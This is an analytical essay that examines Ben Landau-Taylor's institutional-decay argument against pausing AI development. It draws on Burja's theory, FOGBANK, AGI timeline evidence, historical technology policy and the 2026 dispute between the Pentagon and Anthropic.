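# Ben Landau-Taylor on institutional decay and the limits of AI regulation

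## The theory of functional and decayed institutions

Ben Landau-Taylor is an essayist who studies industrial economics at Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm in San Francisco. He argues that people who want governments to slow or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) wrongly assume that public institutions will make good use of extra time and powers. He thinks American institutions are getting worse at their work, and that this will weaken any plan that relies on them.

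Landau-Taylor's main text on the subject is *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). The "Doomers" are AI safety advocates, the people and groups who want policy to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. He concedes that the label is rude. The advocates mainly fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed the most capable humans in any field of thought. They think alignment, the work of making such a system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend, is advancing more slowly than the research that makes AI powerful. Many of them therefore favour an AI pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown of advanced development to gain time for safety. Landau-Taylor is less confident about the danger. He rates the premises of their case from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven", and sees no reason to expect AGI soon.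 But he intends his argument about institutions to hold even if the reader grants every premise.

Landau-Taylor has known the people he criticises for a long time. Much of the worry about AGI came out of the Rationalist movement, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason better. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two of the movement's leaders in 2013 why a campaign to raise awareness of AI risk would help, when it might just as well inspire people to build the technology faster. One of them then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Both already knew the objection, and by his account neither had an answer to it. On LessWrong, the movement's main discussion forum, a commenter on a copy of Landau-Taylor's essay also placed him in the wider Rationalist community "for some time".

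The theory behind Landau-Taylor's view of government comes largely from his employer, Bismarck Analysis, which Samo Burja founded. The Foresight Institute's profile page *Senior Fellow Samo Burja* describes the firm as a political risk consultancy specialising in institutional analysis. Burja is also editor-in-chief of Palladium, a governance magazine that dates from 2018 and belongs to the nonprofit American Governance Foundation. Bismarck helps with the magazine's daily operations and editorial work. The theory, its application to AI and the magazine that published both come from one small circle, so agreement between Burja and Landau-Taylor is not independent evidence for their views.

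Palladium lists eleven essays by Landau-Taylor between February 2020 and October 2026, two of them with co-authors. Their subjects include industrial growth, archaeology, philanthropy, academic fraud and a reformist party in Brazil. Only the 2025 essay is about AI policy, and none is a detailed critique of a particular AI law. Readers have to piece together his view of AI governance from that essay and from what he and Burja have written about institutions in general.

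### How an institution decays

Burja summarises the theory in *Why Civilizations Collapse*, which he wrote for Palladium in 2020. He uses the term social technology for designed ways of organising people, such as a bureaucracy or a legal system, and he holds that a tiny number of designers devise them. He points out that new organisations and social forms often appear within a single generation, which he thinks is far too fast for mass action or gradual evolution to explain. One can look in J. Edgar Hoover's papers, for example, to learn why the FBI exists. A functional institution is an organisation that does what it is nominally for. Burja thinks such organisations are rare and that they work because of a capable founder.

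A founder with a large project soon needs more people than he can trust. Burja argues that bureaucracies split work into narrow tasks because of this distrust, whereas most accounts cite efficiency. A narrow task lets the founder use people whose aims differ from his own "without empowering" them. The worker who fits car doors, for example, has no say in what the factory makes. The drawback is that few people see the whole project, and an organisation that divides work too far can no longer carry out its original mission. Burja has added elsewhere that procedures suit the circumstances in which they were written. When circumstances change, the procedures need rewriting, and only someone who knows why they exist can do it well. An appointed chief executive may lack that knowledge and so be just another bureaucrat, despite officially heading the organisation.

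When a founder leaves, the institution faces the succession problem, which is the difficulty of handing both the skill and the power to run it to the next leader. Either can be lost. Burja gives the example of a pharaoh's son, who needs a feel for diplomacy, public order and famine prevention that his father may be unable to teach. He also needs his father's base of power, since without it even a skilled heir is open to usurpation. Secrecy makes the handover harder. If a founder hides an institution's real purpose behind a false public one, recruits who "don't get the joke", as Burja puts it, may believe the false one.

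Successors can repeat an institution's procedures without understanding them. Burja describes such people as "role-playing the forms left behind by their predecessors". The result is a decayed institution, an organisation that keeps its outward form and standing after losing the knowledge or will to do its task.

Burja argues that institutional decay can go unnoticed. He asks his reader to imagine an Institute of Pottery that has lost the ability to train good potters. It would go on awarding certificates, and it could rely on healthier organisations to cover the gap. The few people able to judge the pots would have gone, so the failure would stay hidden until some outside demand exposed it and surprised everyone. Burja thinks civilisations collapse when many institutions decay together and no healthy ones remain to cover for them. He suggests that the late Roman economy shrank by about 1%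 a year for two hundred years while its accounts looked much the same. Compounded, that rate leaves about 13% of the starting output, though no single year would have felt like a catastrophe. Burja gives no source for the 1%, so the calculation shows how a collapse could escape notice but is not evidence that Rome's did.

Landau-Taylor's version of the theory is more cyclical. Social systems have "brief sharp spikes" of functionality, when somebody designs new institutional forms and others copy them. They then decay gradually over long periods, until the next working form arises from within or arrives from outside. He thinks the United States is well into a period of decay. He says an Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than an Obama administration, and an Obama administration better than a Biden one. His case against delaying AI depends heavily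 on this ranking, but he hardly argues for it and says that the decline in competence is no longer controversial. Readers have to go to Burja for the mechanism and the examples.

### FOGBANK

Burja's best example is a classified material, code-named FOGBANK, that the United States needs to make nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the weapons programme's staff knew how to produce it. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is now responsible for the arsenal, later tried to make more, it could not. Re-engineering the material took ten years and, according to Palladium, millions of dollars.

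The case fits the theory closely. The agency still had its budget, legal authority and standing, but it had lost knowledge that particular people once held. An organisation has little chance to notice such a loss while nobody is asking for a new batch. The test was also unusually clear, because a material either meets its specification or it doesn't, and an organisation can't hide a failure behind an annual report.

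It is less clear what the case proves about institutions in general. Burja says that such losses become "the rule" in a dysfunctional society, but one episode can't establish that. He would need some idea of how many comparable skills the weapons programme kept over the same decades, and he offers none. The outcome also counts slightly against him, because the agency found the gap and closed it at great expense, which a thoroughly decayed institution should not have managed. FOGBANK looks more like a costly lapse in an organisation that still partly worked. That may be the more useful picture for AI policy, since few government bodies are wholly functional or wholly decayed.

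### Who makes the law

Burja applies the same distinction between form and function to American government. He writes in Palladium that the Supreme Court makes most of the law, together with the civil service "when it chooses what to implement and how", and that presidents add some by executive order. He calls Congress, the official lawmaker, "vestigial". By law he means the rules that actually govern conduct, whatever the official texts say, as a historian would describe the customs of medieval Iceland.

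Burja is not writing about AI here, but his argument also applies to AI statutes. Suppose Congress required developers to carry out adequate safety tests before releasing a powerful model. Officials would have to decide which models count as powerful, what makes a test adequate, how many inspectors to hire, and which violations to pursue. A company that disliked these decisions would sue, and judges would decide whether the officials had the authority to make them. Two countries could pass the same law and end up with quite different regulation. Predicting what a bill will do therefore requires examining the agency that would administer it, and most of Burja's theory is about how hard that is to do from outside.

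"Vestigial" is surely too strong. Burja offers no count of rules or rulings to support it, and Congress still decides whether an agency exists and how much money it gets. But the argument about AI requires only that officials and judges settle much of what a statute means in practice, which few students of American government would deny. The power to create agencies also matters under Burja's own theory. If institutions work best when a capable founder has just designed them, a law that sets up a new body under such a person has better prospects than a law that gives new duties to an old one.

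### Strong states and industrial growth

None of this is a general case against government. Burja counts the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program, both federal, among the most successful institutional projects in history. Landau-Taylor went further in *How State Capacity Drives Industrialization*, a 2020 essay with Oberon Dixon-Luinenburg. According to the essay's summary in Palladium, "every wealthy country on Earth" industrialised through state-led development, as South Korea did, and state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is necessary for coordinating long-term industrial investment.

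South Korea's military government under Park Chung-hee is an example of a government with plenty of capacity. According to the policy journal American Affairs, it arrested the country's leading businessmen, then offered to spare them further jail time if they built factories. They still had to pay fines in company shares. Thirteen of them received further concessions if they met export targets. Park chose the industries himself: cement, electricity, synthetic fibre, iron and oil refining. South Korea had little expertise and no comparative advantage in these, but Park thought a rich nation and a strong army required them. He also nationalised oil refining and the banks.

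A bargain of this kind depends on the state's ability to tell whether a firm has met its target and to punish it if it hasn't. Export figures help with the first, because foreign customers have no reason to buy a firm's goods just to please a Korean ministry. A government without those abilities could copy the programme's rules and end up handing out favours. Landau-Taylor can therefore credit the Korean state with industrial growth and still expect little from an American regulator, because his complaint is about what a particular state is able to do.

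The historical claim is much more open to dispute than the summary suggests. Economists are still measuring what Korean industrial policy achieved; Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, used new data to study the effects of a later phase, the drive for heavy and chemical industry of 1973–1979. Ogilvie (2022), in *State Capacity and Economic Growth*, examined what states spent their resources on between about 1500 and 1850, including war, infrastructure and industrial policy. She concluded, contrary to the claim, that history does not teach us to build a capacious state. Her period ends a century before Park, so she does not refute the Korean case, but her work casts doubt on the word "every", since the first countries to industrialise did so within that period. Her focus on spending also suggests that the idea of state capacity leaves something out, since a government can be very good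 at carrying out a harmful decision.

### What would count against the theory

When Burja posted *Functional Institutions Are the Exception* on LessWrong, one reader found the points interesting but "sorely lacking positive and negative examples". Another agreed with much of the essay but complained that it made bold claims in rapid succession and supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple models. One was that building a functional institution from scratch is much easier than repairing a broken one. Burja replied that the essay was a compressed chapter from the middle of a book draft, and that the evidence was in the pieces it linked to. He defended the style by arguing that academic writing has gone too far in displaying diligence, which is easy to fake, and that a claim should be judged on its own strength, much as the best proof is the simplest valid one.

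The comparison with proofs doesn't help him, because a reader can check a short proof by reading it, whereas a generalisation about most institutions depends on facts outside the essay. The reply is partly fair, and *Why Civilizations Collapse* does contain more cases, but it has almost none that don't fit his theory.

Readers of Burja's related essay on bureaucracy tested his theory on a case he had not picked, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that has managed water and generated electricity in a poor region of the South since 1933. One reader pointed out that by Burja's standards the agency ought to be abandoned and ineffective, since its creator is long dead and it has taken on unrelated tasks. Yet the region has electricity and modern farms, so the reader concluded that the agency fitted the theory badly. Another reader concluded from the same description that it fitted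 well. Since two people can apply the theory to the same facts and get opposite answers, it is not yet clear what would count as evidence against it.

Burja comes close to admitting this about one of his own conjectures. He suggests in Palladium that the Industrial Revolution may have stopped in the West, and that Americans moved factories abroad because they had lost the skill to run them. He calls the hypothesis "strikingly hard to defeat" and seems to mean this as a point in its favour, but it is at least as much a reason for caution. Falling pollution might show that industry is dying or that it has become cleaner, and if failure hides itself, any sign of health can be explained as a disguise. Landau-Taylor's cycles add another way to avoid refutation, because he gives no dates for the spikes and so can fit an improvement as easily as a decline.

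The theory could still be tested if someone defined its terms in advance. A researcher could choose a set of long-lived organisations, write down what each is for, find a measure of its work that the organisation does not produce itself, and follow that measure through several changes of leadership. Burja should expect the measure to fall in most cases after the founder is gone, unless an unusually able successor redesigns the organisation. If most of the organisations held steady or improved under ordinary successors, that would be strong evidence against the theory. South Korea is an awkward case because it went on growing richer for decades after Park died in 1979. Perhaps he solved the succession problem, or perhaps his successors were founders in their own right, but a supporter of the theory should say which before looking at the growth figures.

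Another LessWrong reader offered a rival explanation, arguing that large bureaucracies escape their owners' control because of their size and that the passage of time has little to do with it. His example was the US Department of Homeland Security, created after the 2001 attacks with a clear goal that, he said, had almost no bearing on how the department worked from the start. If Burja is right, a new AI agency with a gifted first director has a decent chance for as long as that director stays, but if the reader is right, the agency would have to remain small, whoever ran it. In either case, a useful test, similar to the FOGBANK one, would be whether the agency's own staff can find a dangerous ability in a model that its developer has declared safe.

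## A pause in AI development

Supporters of an AI pause want to postpone AGI because they expect the world to be better prepared for it later. Landau-Taylor thinks they have no good reason to expect this. He considers a delay that moves AGI from 2027 to 2032, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A delay helps only if society will respond to AGI better at the later date than at the earlier one.
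2. American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years from now would make the response worse.
3. Over longer periods institutions decay and recover in cycles, and nobody knows when AGI will come. It might arrive in this cycle, the next one, or the twentieth from now.
4. An arbitrary delay could therefore push AGI into a less competent period as easily as into a more competent one.

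Landau-Taylor concludes that anyone who wants to change the timing of AGI must know both when it is due and how institutions will change, and that supporters of a pause know neither. He adds that if he were convinced AGI was coming in the present cycle, he would want it "to come sooner", before institutional decay spread further.

Landau-Taylor allows two exceptions. The first is a group that plans to take power itself, which would have a reason to want more time. The second is Yudkowsky's proposal to halt AI research until scientists can engineer far more intelligent humans, who would then solve alignment. Landau-Taylor thinks the plan is absurd but grants that it would help if its premises were true. On wildly optimistic assumptions, he expects it to take fifty years, with twenty-five to develop the technology and twenty-five for the children to grow up. He thinks a century or several centuries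 is more likely. One LessWrong reader of the essay offered to bet against "several centuries" and argued that more intelligent people would also govern better. If the reader is right, a pause would lead to a more competent society, but only if it lasted decades.

Landau-Taylor's cycles of brief improvement and long decline don't quite support the words "as easily". Suppose, with invented figures, that a cycle lasts 100 years, and that competence falls by half a point a year until a burst of reform restores all 50 points. A five-year delay from a random moment then has a 95% chance of losing 2.5 points and a 5% chance of gaining 47.5. It usually does slight harm and occasionally does a lot of good, and the two cancel on average. So if we have no idea when AGI is coming, we should expect a delay to make no difference to competence on average. The argument that a delay does harm requires AGI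 to arrive during the present decline.

### Is American government getting worse?

Landau-Taylor's evidence for the decline is little more than his ranking of three presidents' administrations. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, makes a fuller case in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). She says state capacity has fallen across the advanced democracies. Her explanation differs from Burja's account of lost knowledge. She argues that when Congress passes a law that leaves room for judgement, each layer of officials reads it more strictly than the layer above, because an official takes less personal risk by demanding too much caution than by allowing a mistake.

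Pahlka's example is the federal law on computer security. It lists about three hundred protective measures, and a competent team should choose the ones that suit its project. In practice, she says, officials make teams adopt all of them. This can add years to the work and takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure. Hiring has the same problem. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software and then applied for a job there. The personnel office couldn't match the programming tools on his résumé to the job description, so it rejected him and advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. The Pentagon hired him only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

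The same government has also done some technically hard things well. The Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. The federal personnel office and the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, ran a pilot in which experts assessed applicants in their own fields, and Pahlka says this produced better hires. She counts the Covid response as a failure, and much of it was, but the federal programme Operation Warp Speed helped bring vaccines into use within a year of the virus's discovery.

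None of these cases measures a change over time. Pahlka reports that agencies take four years on average to make a regulation with public comment, citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is slow, but she gives no earlier figure to show that agencies used to be faster. Her better argument for a trend is that mandates pile up over the decades and agencies must comply with all of them at once, so the total burden keeps growing even if every rule is sensible.

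That makes the decline plausible, but also makes it look easier to reverse than Landau-Taylor suggests. The law never barred experts from assessing applicants, though many federal managers thought it did, so the hiring pilot didn't need a new statute. An agency may need ten years to recover a lost skill, as happened with FOGBANK, but it can stop misreading its own rules fairly quickly. Five years might then be long enough for some real improvement.

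Pahlka's four-year figure also suggests that a pause could help even a government that isn't improving. She calls such a delay a "death sentence" for an AI project because the technology will be out of date after four months. She is writing about agencies' own use of AI, but a regulator of private companies would face the same mismatch. If development slowed, an agency working at its current pace could finish its rules while the systems they covered were still in use. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that dangerous AI would probably do lesser damage before it threatened everyone, and that slower development would leave more time to respond and fix mistakes.

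Landau-Taylor says that supporters of a pause, Yudkowsky aside, cannot name any mechanism by which going slower leads to better decisions. One such mechanism is that slower development gives agencies more time to respond to each change in the technology. This fails only if agencies slow down as much as the technology does, which is a much stronger claim than that they are getting worse.

### Time for alignment research

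The main reply on LessWrong was that Landau-Taylor had misunderstood why people want to buy time. One reader wrote that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical work on alignment and aren't counting on better institutions. Technical progress "tends to be cumulative at all timescales", whereas institutions can get worse. Later researchers can build on everything earlier ones published, even if the government has become less competent in the meantime.

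I think this reply is mostly right, though FOGBANK suggests it can be taken too far. Published research is harder to lose than a classified recipe that a few people know. But somebody still has to understand the research and apply it, and a company in a hurry might do neither.

Readers also disagreed about how fast the knowledge is growing. One doubted that the past ten years of theoretical work clearly amounted to 10% of what the problem needs, and guessed that a hundred years of slowly building up the field would give a 25% chance of success. Another was much more hopeful, citing progress in working out what algorithms neural networks learn. This second reader also estimated that the field has been so small that its total spending on technical and governance work over twenty years is less than the annual budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory (about €1.2 billion).

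Landau-Taylor says the arguments that AI is dangerous are more than strong enough to justify technical research. The main gap in his argument is that he doesn't say how that research would affect the value of a delay.

As an invented example, suppose that a good outcome requires both competent institutions and knowledge of alignment, and that its probability is the product of the two. Institutional competence is now 0.50 and falls to 0.45 over a five-year pause. Alignment knowledge starts at 0.40.

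| | Competence | Alignment knowledge | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Pause, fast research | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| Pause, slow research | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.189 |

The pause breaks even when alignment knowledge reaches 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.444. To make up for a 10% fall in competence, knowledge has to grow by about 11% over the five years, or a little over 2% a year.

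Landau-Taylor describes the decay as gradual, and his ranking starts with Eisenhower, who left office in 1961. Even if the government's competence had halved between then and Obama's inauguration in 2009, it would have fallen by only about 1.4% a year. Alignment is a young and small field, so it could probably grow faster than that. Landau-Taylor could answer that the decline has sped up since 2009, but he would then need evidence about its rate.

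The multiplication is a simplification. One LessWrong reader thought alignment might be easy enough for "even highly flawed humans and orgs" to manage, in which case a fall in competence would do less harm than the table suggests. But institutional decay might slow the research itself, and a pause that stopped companies from building new models would deprive alignment researchers of newer systems to study. A pause would work better if it let them keep studying existing models.

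If the date of AGI is completely unknown, a delay leaves competence unchanged on average, as in the hundred-year cycle above. Any gain in alignment knowledge then makes the delay worthwhile on average, provided that the gain doesn't depend on the stage of the cycle. Landau-Taylor uses ignorance about timing to argue against a pause, but it supports one once alignment research is taken into account. His case is stronger if AGI is coming soon, but he says there is no reason to believe that it is.

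### What the advocates ask for

Landau-Taylor says that slowing AI down is the only policy most AI safety advocates agree on. The groups he names include the Center for AI Safety, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Pause AI. A LessWrong reader objected that Landau-Taylor "far overstates" how many policy organisations are working towards a pause. The reader thought these organisations much more commonly seek transparency about AI development, more safety research, the groundwork for international agreements, and slower progress in China. The objection did not cover campaign groups, which do call for a pause.

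If the reader is right, the argument about timing misses much of what these organisations do. A law that makes companies disclose their safety tests could be useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2060. Landau-Taylor's doubts about institutions would still apply, because an agency without technical staff can't do much with the disclosures. But that is an objection to weak enforcement, and asking for less information would be an odd response to it.

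An organiser from PauseAI gave a more ambitious reply, arguing that "the real value of a Pause is the coordination we get along the way". A treaty needs monitoring and enforcement, which governments must negotiate. They will do so only if their citizens understand the danger and can make themselves heard over corporate lobbying. The organiser argued that a society that had done all this would be better able to handle AI.

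The organiser has a point about an international pause that held. Governments able to agree on and enforce one would be more capable than those Landau-Taylor describes, so he shouldn't assume that the same declining institutions would be in charge afterwards. But this is no reason to think the campaign will succeed. A campaign might also win a much weaker law without building any of the public understanding on the organiser's list, and then most of the promised benefit would be missing.

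### How soon AGI might come

Landau-Taylor bases his view of AGI timelines mainly on the weakness of other people's forecasts. He says that these forecasts depend on the intuitions of technologists who already agree with the forecaster, and that such reasoning failed to predict earlier breakthroughs. He argues that expressing a forecast as a probability distribution doesn't help, because the distribution needs supporting reasons too.

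This is fair, but a lack of good forecasts doesn't make an early date unlikely. One LessWrong reader compared the problem to asteroid defence, which is worth building even if nobody knows whether an asteroid will hit next year.

Landau-Taylor returned to AI in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a history of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. It begins after the First World War, when British politicians expected bombing to wipe out Europe, and goes on to nuclear winter, overpopulation and global warming. Each time, he argues, intellectuals show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, and then they or their followers conclude without good grounds that it is close. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and loses interest.

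Landau-Taylor thinks AI forecasts follow the pattern. In a long 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed a path to transformative AI that she admitted was "relatively unrealistic", because it was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario, took its title from the single most likely year for AGI, while its authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor concludes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation, though he says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

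Landau-Taylor still sees no sign that AGI is near. In the new essay, he doesn't return to the pause, American decline, or his remark about wanting AGI sooner. He also doesn't examine what current AI systems can do, though a judgement on technical merits would have to start there.

The history is also better evidence about how destructive AGI would be than about when it will arrive. Landau-Taylor credits the interwar pessimists with foreseeing the bombing of cities, and he notes that the new weapons they feared did arrive. They were wrong to think that civilisation wouldn't survive them. By analogy, AGI could arrive on schedule and be much less destructive than Yudkowsky fears, but the argument about a pause depends on the arrival date.

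In July 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looked at the technical evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He drew partly on METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI system fails at it more than half the time. That length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The best systems had reached tasks of 12 to 24 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure.

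Wiblin gave several reasons for caution. Software is probably what AI does best, because a computer can check the result and companies can train on the feedback. METR's human workers were also new to each project, and someone who already knew the code might have needed far less time. Finally, a 50% success rate combines very different results. By METR's rule of thumb, a system always completes about a third of the tasks at that level, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

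AI was much weaker at messy work. When an AI managed a real shop in San Francisco, the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent. On a new test involving a month of office work, the leading model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Wiblin thought that systems were improving at such work, having gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but he couldn't tell whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidier tasks was narrowing.

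He was also unsure what to make of an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026. The model had worked methodically through the possible approaches, whereas he was waiting for a flash of insight. AI systems have settled much more famous mathematical problems since then, so the result looks more significant now than it did in July.

Wiblin moved his forecast for AGI about a year earlier. He considered it imaginable that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a very real chance that this would take until the mid-2030s. Many forecasters expect automated AI research to lead quickly to AGI, though the two are not the same. He also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then working for the US government, who wrote in March that timelines of one to four years "are consistent with existing trends".

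Some people in the industry think superintelligence might arrive in 2028, and others think it is 15 to 25 years away. Wiblin traced the disagreement to unanswered questions, such as whether training on tasks with checkable answers also improves performance on other work, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research.

Landau-Taylor can fairly say that nobody has a model precise enough to predict the year AGI will arrive, but his claim that there is no good reason to expect it soon is much harder to defend. A measured ability that doubles every four months is a reason, though not a conclusive one. His argument also doesn't depend on the exact year, only on whether AGI will come before American institutions recover. Since he expects decay to last for long periods, AGI could easily arrive within the present cycle even if it is 25 years away.

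### If AGI comes during the decline

His own conditional then applies, and he should want AGI sooner. He would have to see a delay as harmful rather than as a gamble, and perhaps favour faster development. One LessWrong reader called this "nakedly accelerationist" and inconsistent with his view that AGI isn't near, but the two are consistent, since he is only saying what he would want if that view turned out to be wrong. His position does imply, though, that he would want to hurry more as the danger looked more urgent.

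The conditional makes sense only if institutions are all that matters. If alignment research matters too, an early AGI usually strengthens the case for delay, because researchers will have had less time and each advance will add proportionally more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI is so close that alignment knowledge stands at 0.10 instead of 0.40. Knowledge then needs to rise only to about 0.111 to offset the same fall in competence, from 0.50 to 0.45. An increase of 0.02, too small to justify the pause in the earlier example, would now be more than enough.

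There is also a tension with Landau-Taylor's own remedy, improving institutions in general, which takes years. If reform has a decent chance of working, an early AGI would arrive before it had done much good, and a pause would give reformers more time. If reform has almost no chance, hurrying makes more sense, but there is less reason to recommend reform as the better use of a career.

Support for a pause has shifted towards a version that Landau-Taylor's argument fits less well. Wiblin, who decided against signing a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause, now thinks that the benefits of slowing down are about to outweigh the drawbacks. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want to build the capacity for a coordinated pause in case future evidence shows that one is necessary. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling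 for an international effort to build the tools for managing the pace of AI development.

Landau-Taylor objects to an arbitrary delay by people who are "fumbling in the dark". A pause that began only after, say, a model had shown a specific dangerous ability would not be arbitrary in that sense, and planning the pause would not require predicting when AGI will arrive. It would still need people who could recognise the ability and force every company to stop.

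## Federal intervention in AI

A government able to stop every AI company could also decide to use the technology itself. Landau-Taylor expects the American government to do so if AI safety advocates convince it that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies. He thinks officials would "not simply regulate AI to a halt" but would fund and organise the research for military purposes. He says the government has done this with every powerful technology it took seriously in the past hundred years. The work would move from companies to the government, probably to the military, and the same people would probably continue it. He expects some of the advocates to join them in military laboratories working towards AGI.

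Landau-Taylor's forecast could be partly right. The military might spend heavily on AI without prompting from AI safety advocates, or it might buy what companies make and leave the researchers where they are. Either outcome would weaken his argument that lobbying for regulation will backfire.

### How warnings helped start the AI labs

Landau-Taylor cites the founding of the leading AI companies as a precedent. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the effective altruism movement, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's wife,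 Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment.

Other evidence supports this outline. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic. His May 2015 email to Musk, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence because he wrote it before the company existed. In it, Altman said that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

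Landau-Taylor makes a few mistakes, though none changes his overall account. The body he calls Anthropic's Public Benefit Trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, not 2021. The Future of Life Institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so "created to popularize Yudkowsky's views" is too narrow. He also exaggerates when he writes that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's household "controls Anthropic", which has seven founders and large outside investors.

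It is less clear how much the warnings sped up the technology. In 2012, Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition network that set off the current boom. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Neither advance came out of the Rationalist movement. The warnings helped create companies aiming at AGI, but some other company would probably have exploited the same discoveries, perhaps a few years later.

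Landau-Taylor admits that his early forecast was partly wrong. In 2013, he and others who worried about an arms race imagined AI safety researchers competing with foreign projects, as in the Space Race. The race that followed was between American companies seeking profit. In 2025, he again expected the state to take the lead.

Governments can also forbid others to build AI, which entrepreneurs can't do. Altman could only compete with Google or stay out, whereas Congress could stop both companies. But Congress can't stop a Chinese company, and an official who puts China in Google's place will find Altman's reasoning just as persuasive. The precedent is therefore a good guide to what Washington will do if it sees no way to restrain its rivals, but a poor one if it can get an enforceable treaty.

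### What Washington did with earlier technologies

Landau-Taylor doesn't list the technologies he means by "every time", but the atomic bomb is the best example for his claim. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build the bomb. The United States built it first and employed many of the scientists who had been worried, including Szilard. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition urging restraint in its use against Japan, and the government dropped two bombs the next month.

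Spaceflight fits this pattern less neatly. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened the US government into spending heavily on space, but Congress gave the Moon programme to NASA, a civilian agency, while the armed forces developed missiles and spy satellites separately. NASA's share of federal spending passed 4% in the mid-1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 1975, so government enthusiasm for a technology can also fade.

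Civilian nuclear power is a clear counterexample to Landau-Taylor's claim that Washington never allows a powerful technology to be restrained. The government promoted it in the 1950s, but after 1978 federal regulators approved no construction of a new power reactor until 2012. High costs, weak demand, public opposition, and stricter safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident were major reasons. To argue that activists can make things worse, Landau-Taylor compares AI safety advocates to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants. Burning coal did kill a great many people, but his comparison works only if the activists succeeded in restraining nuclear power, which contradicts his claim about Washington.

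When scientists warned the government about their own work in genetic engineering, officials responded with rules rather than a weapons programme. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the research it funded.

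The United States even gave up a class of weapons in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended an offensive programme that dated from the Second World War. His advisers doubted that a country with nuclear arms had much military use for them, and they worried that cheap biological weapons would help poorer enemies. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but secretly expanded its own programme.

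"Every time" is therefore false, but a narrower rule fits all these cases. The federal government rarely gives up a technology that the military badly wants, though it often restrains civilian uses. The navy kept building nuclear submarines throughout the decades when utilities stopped ordering reactors. If AI follows this pattern, the government could restrict companies while developing military systems, which would still be bad news for advocates who want development to stop everywhere.

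A few cases can't establish such a rule, and AI may be unlike all of them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One obvious difference is that the government paid for the bomb, whereas private investors are paying for AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of the strategy's seven main projects would use AI agents to help manage battles, and another would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

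This fits the forecast of a military push for AI, but Hegseth gives no sign that AI safety advocates persuaded him. He cites competition with other countries and the speed of commercial progress. If the Pentagon would have wanted AI anyway, the advocates' lobbying does less harm than Landau-Taylor fears, and any safeguards they win are more valuable.

The memorandum also leaves most of the research to companies. Hegseth wanted to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into AI, and to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to the department's AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from imposing their own limits.

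Anthropic refused. Its contracts barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the limits. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential.

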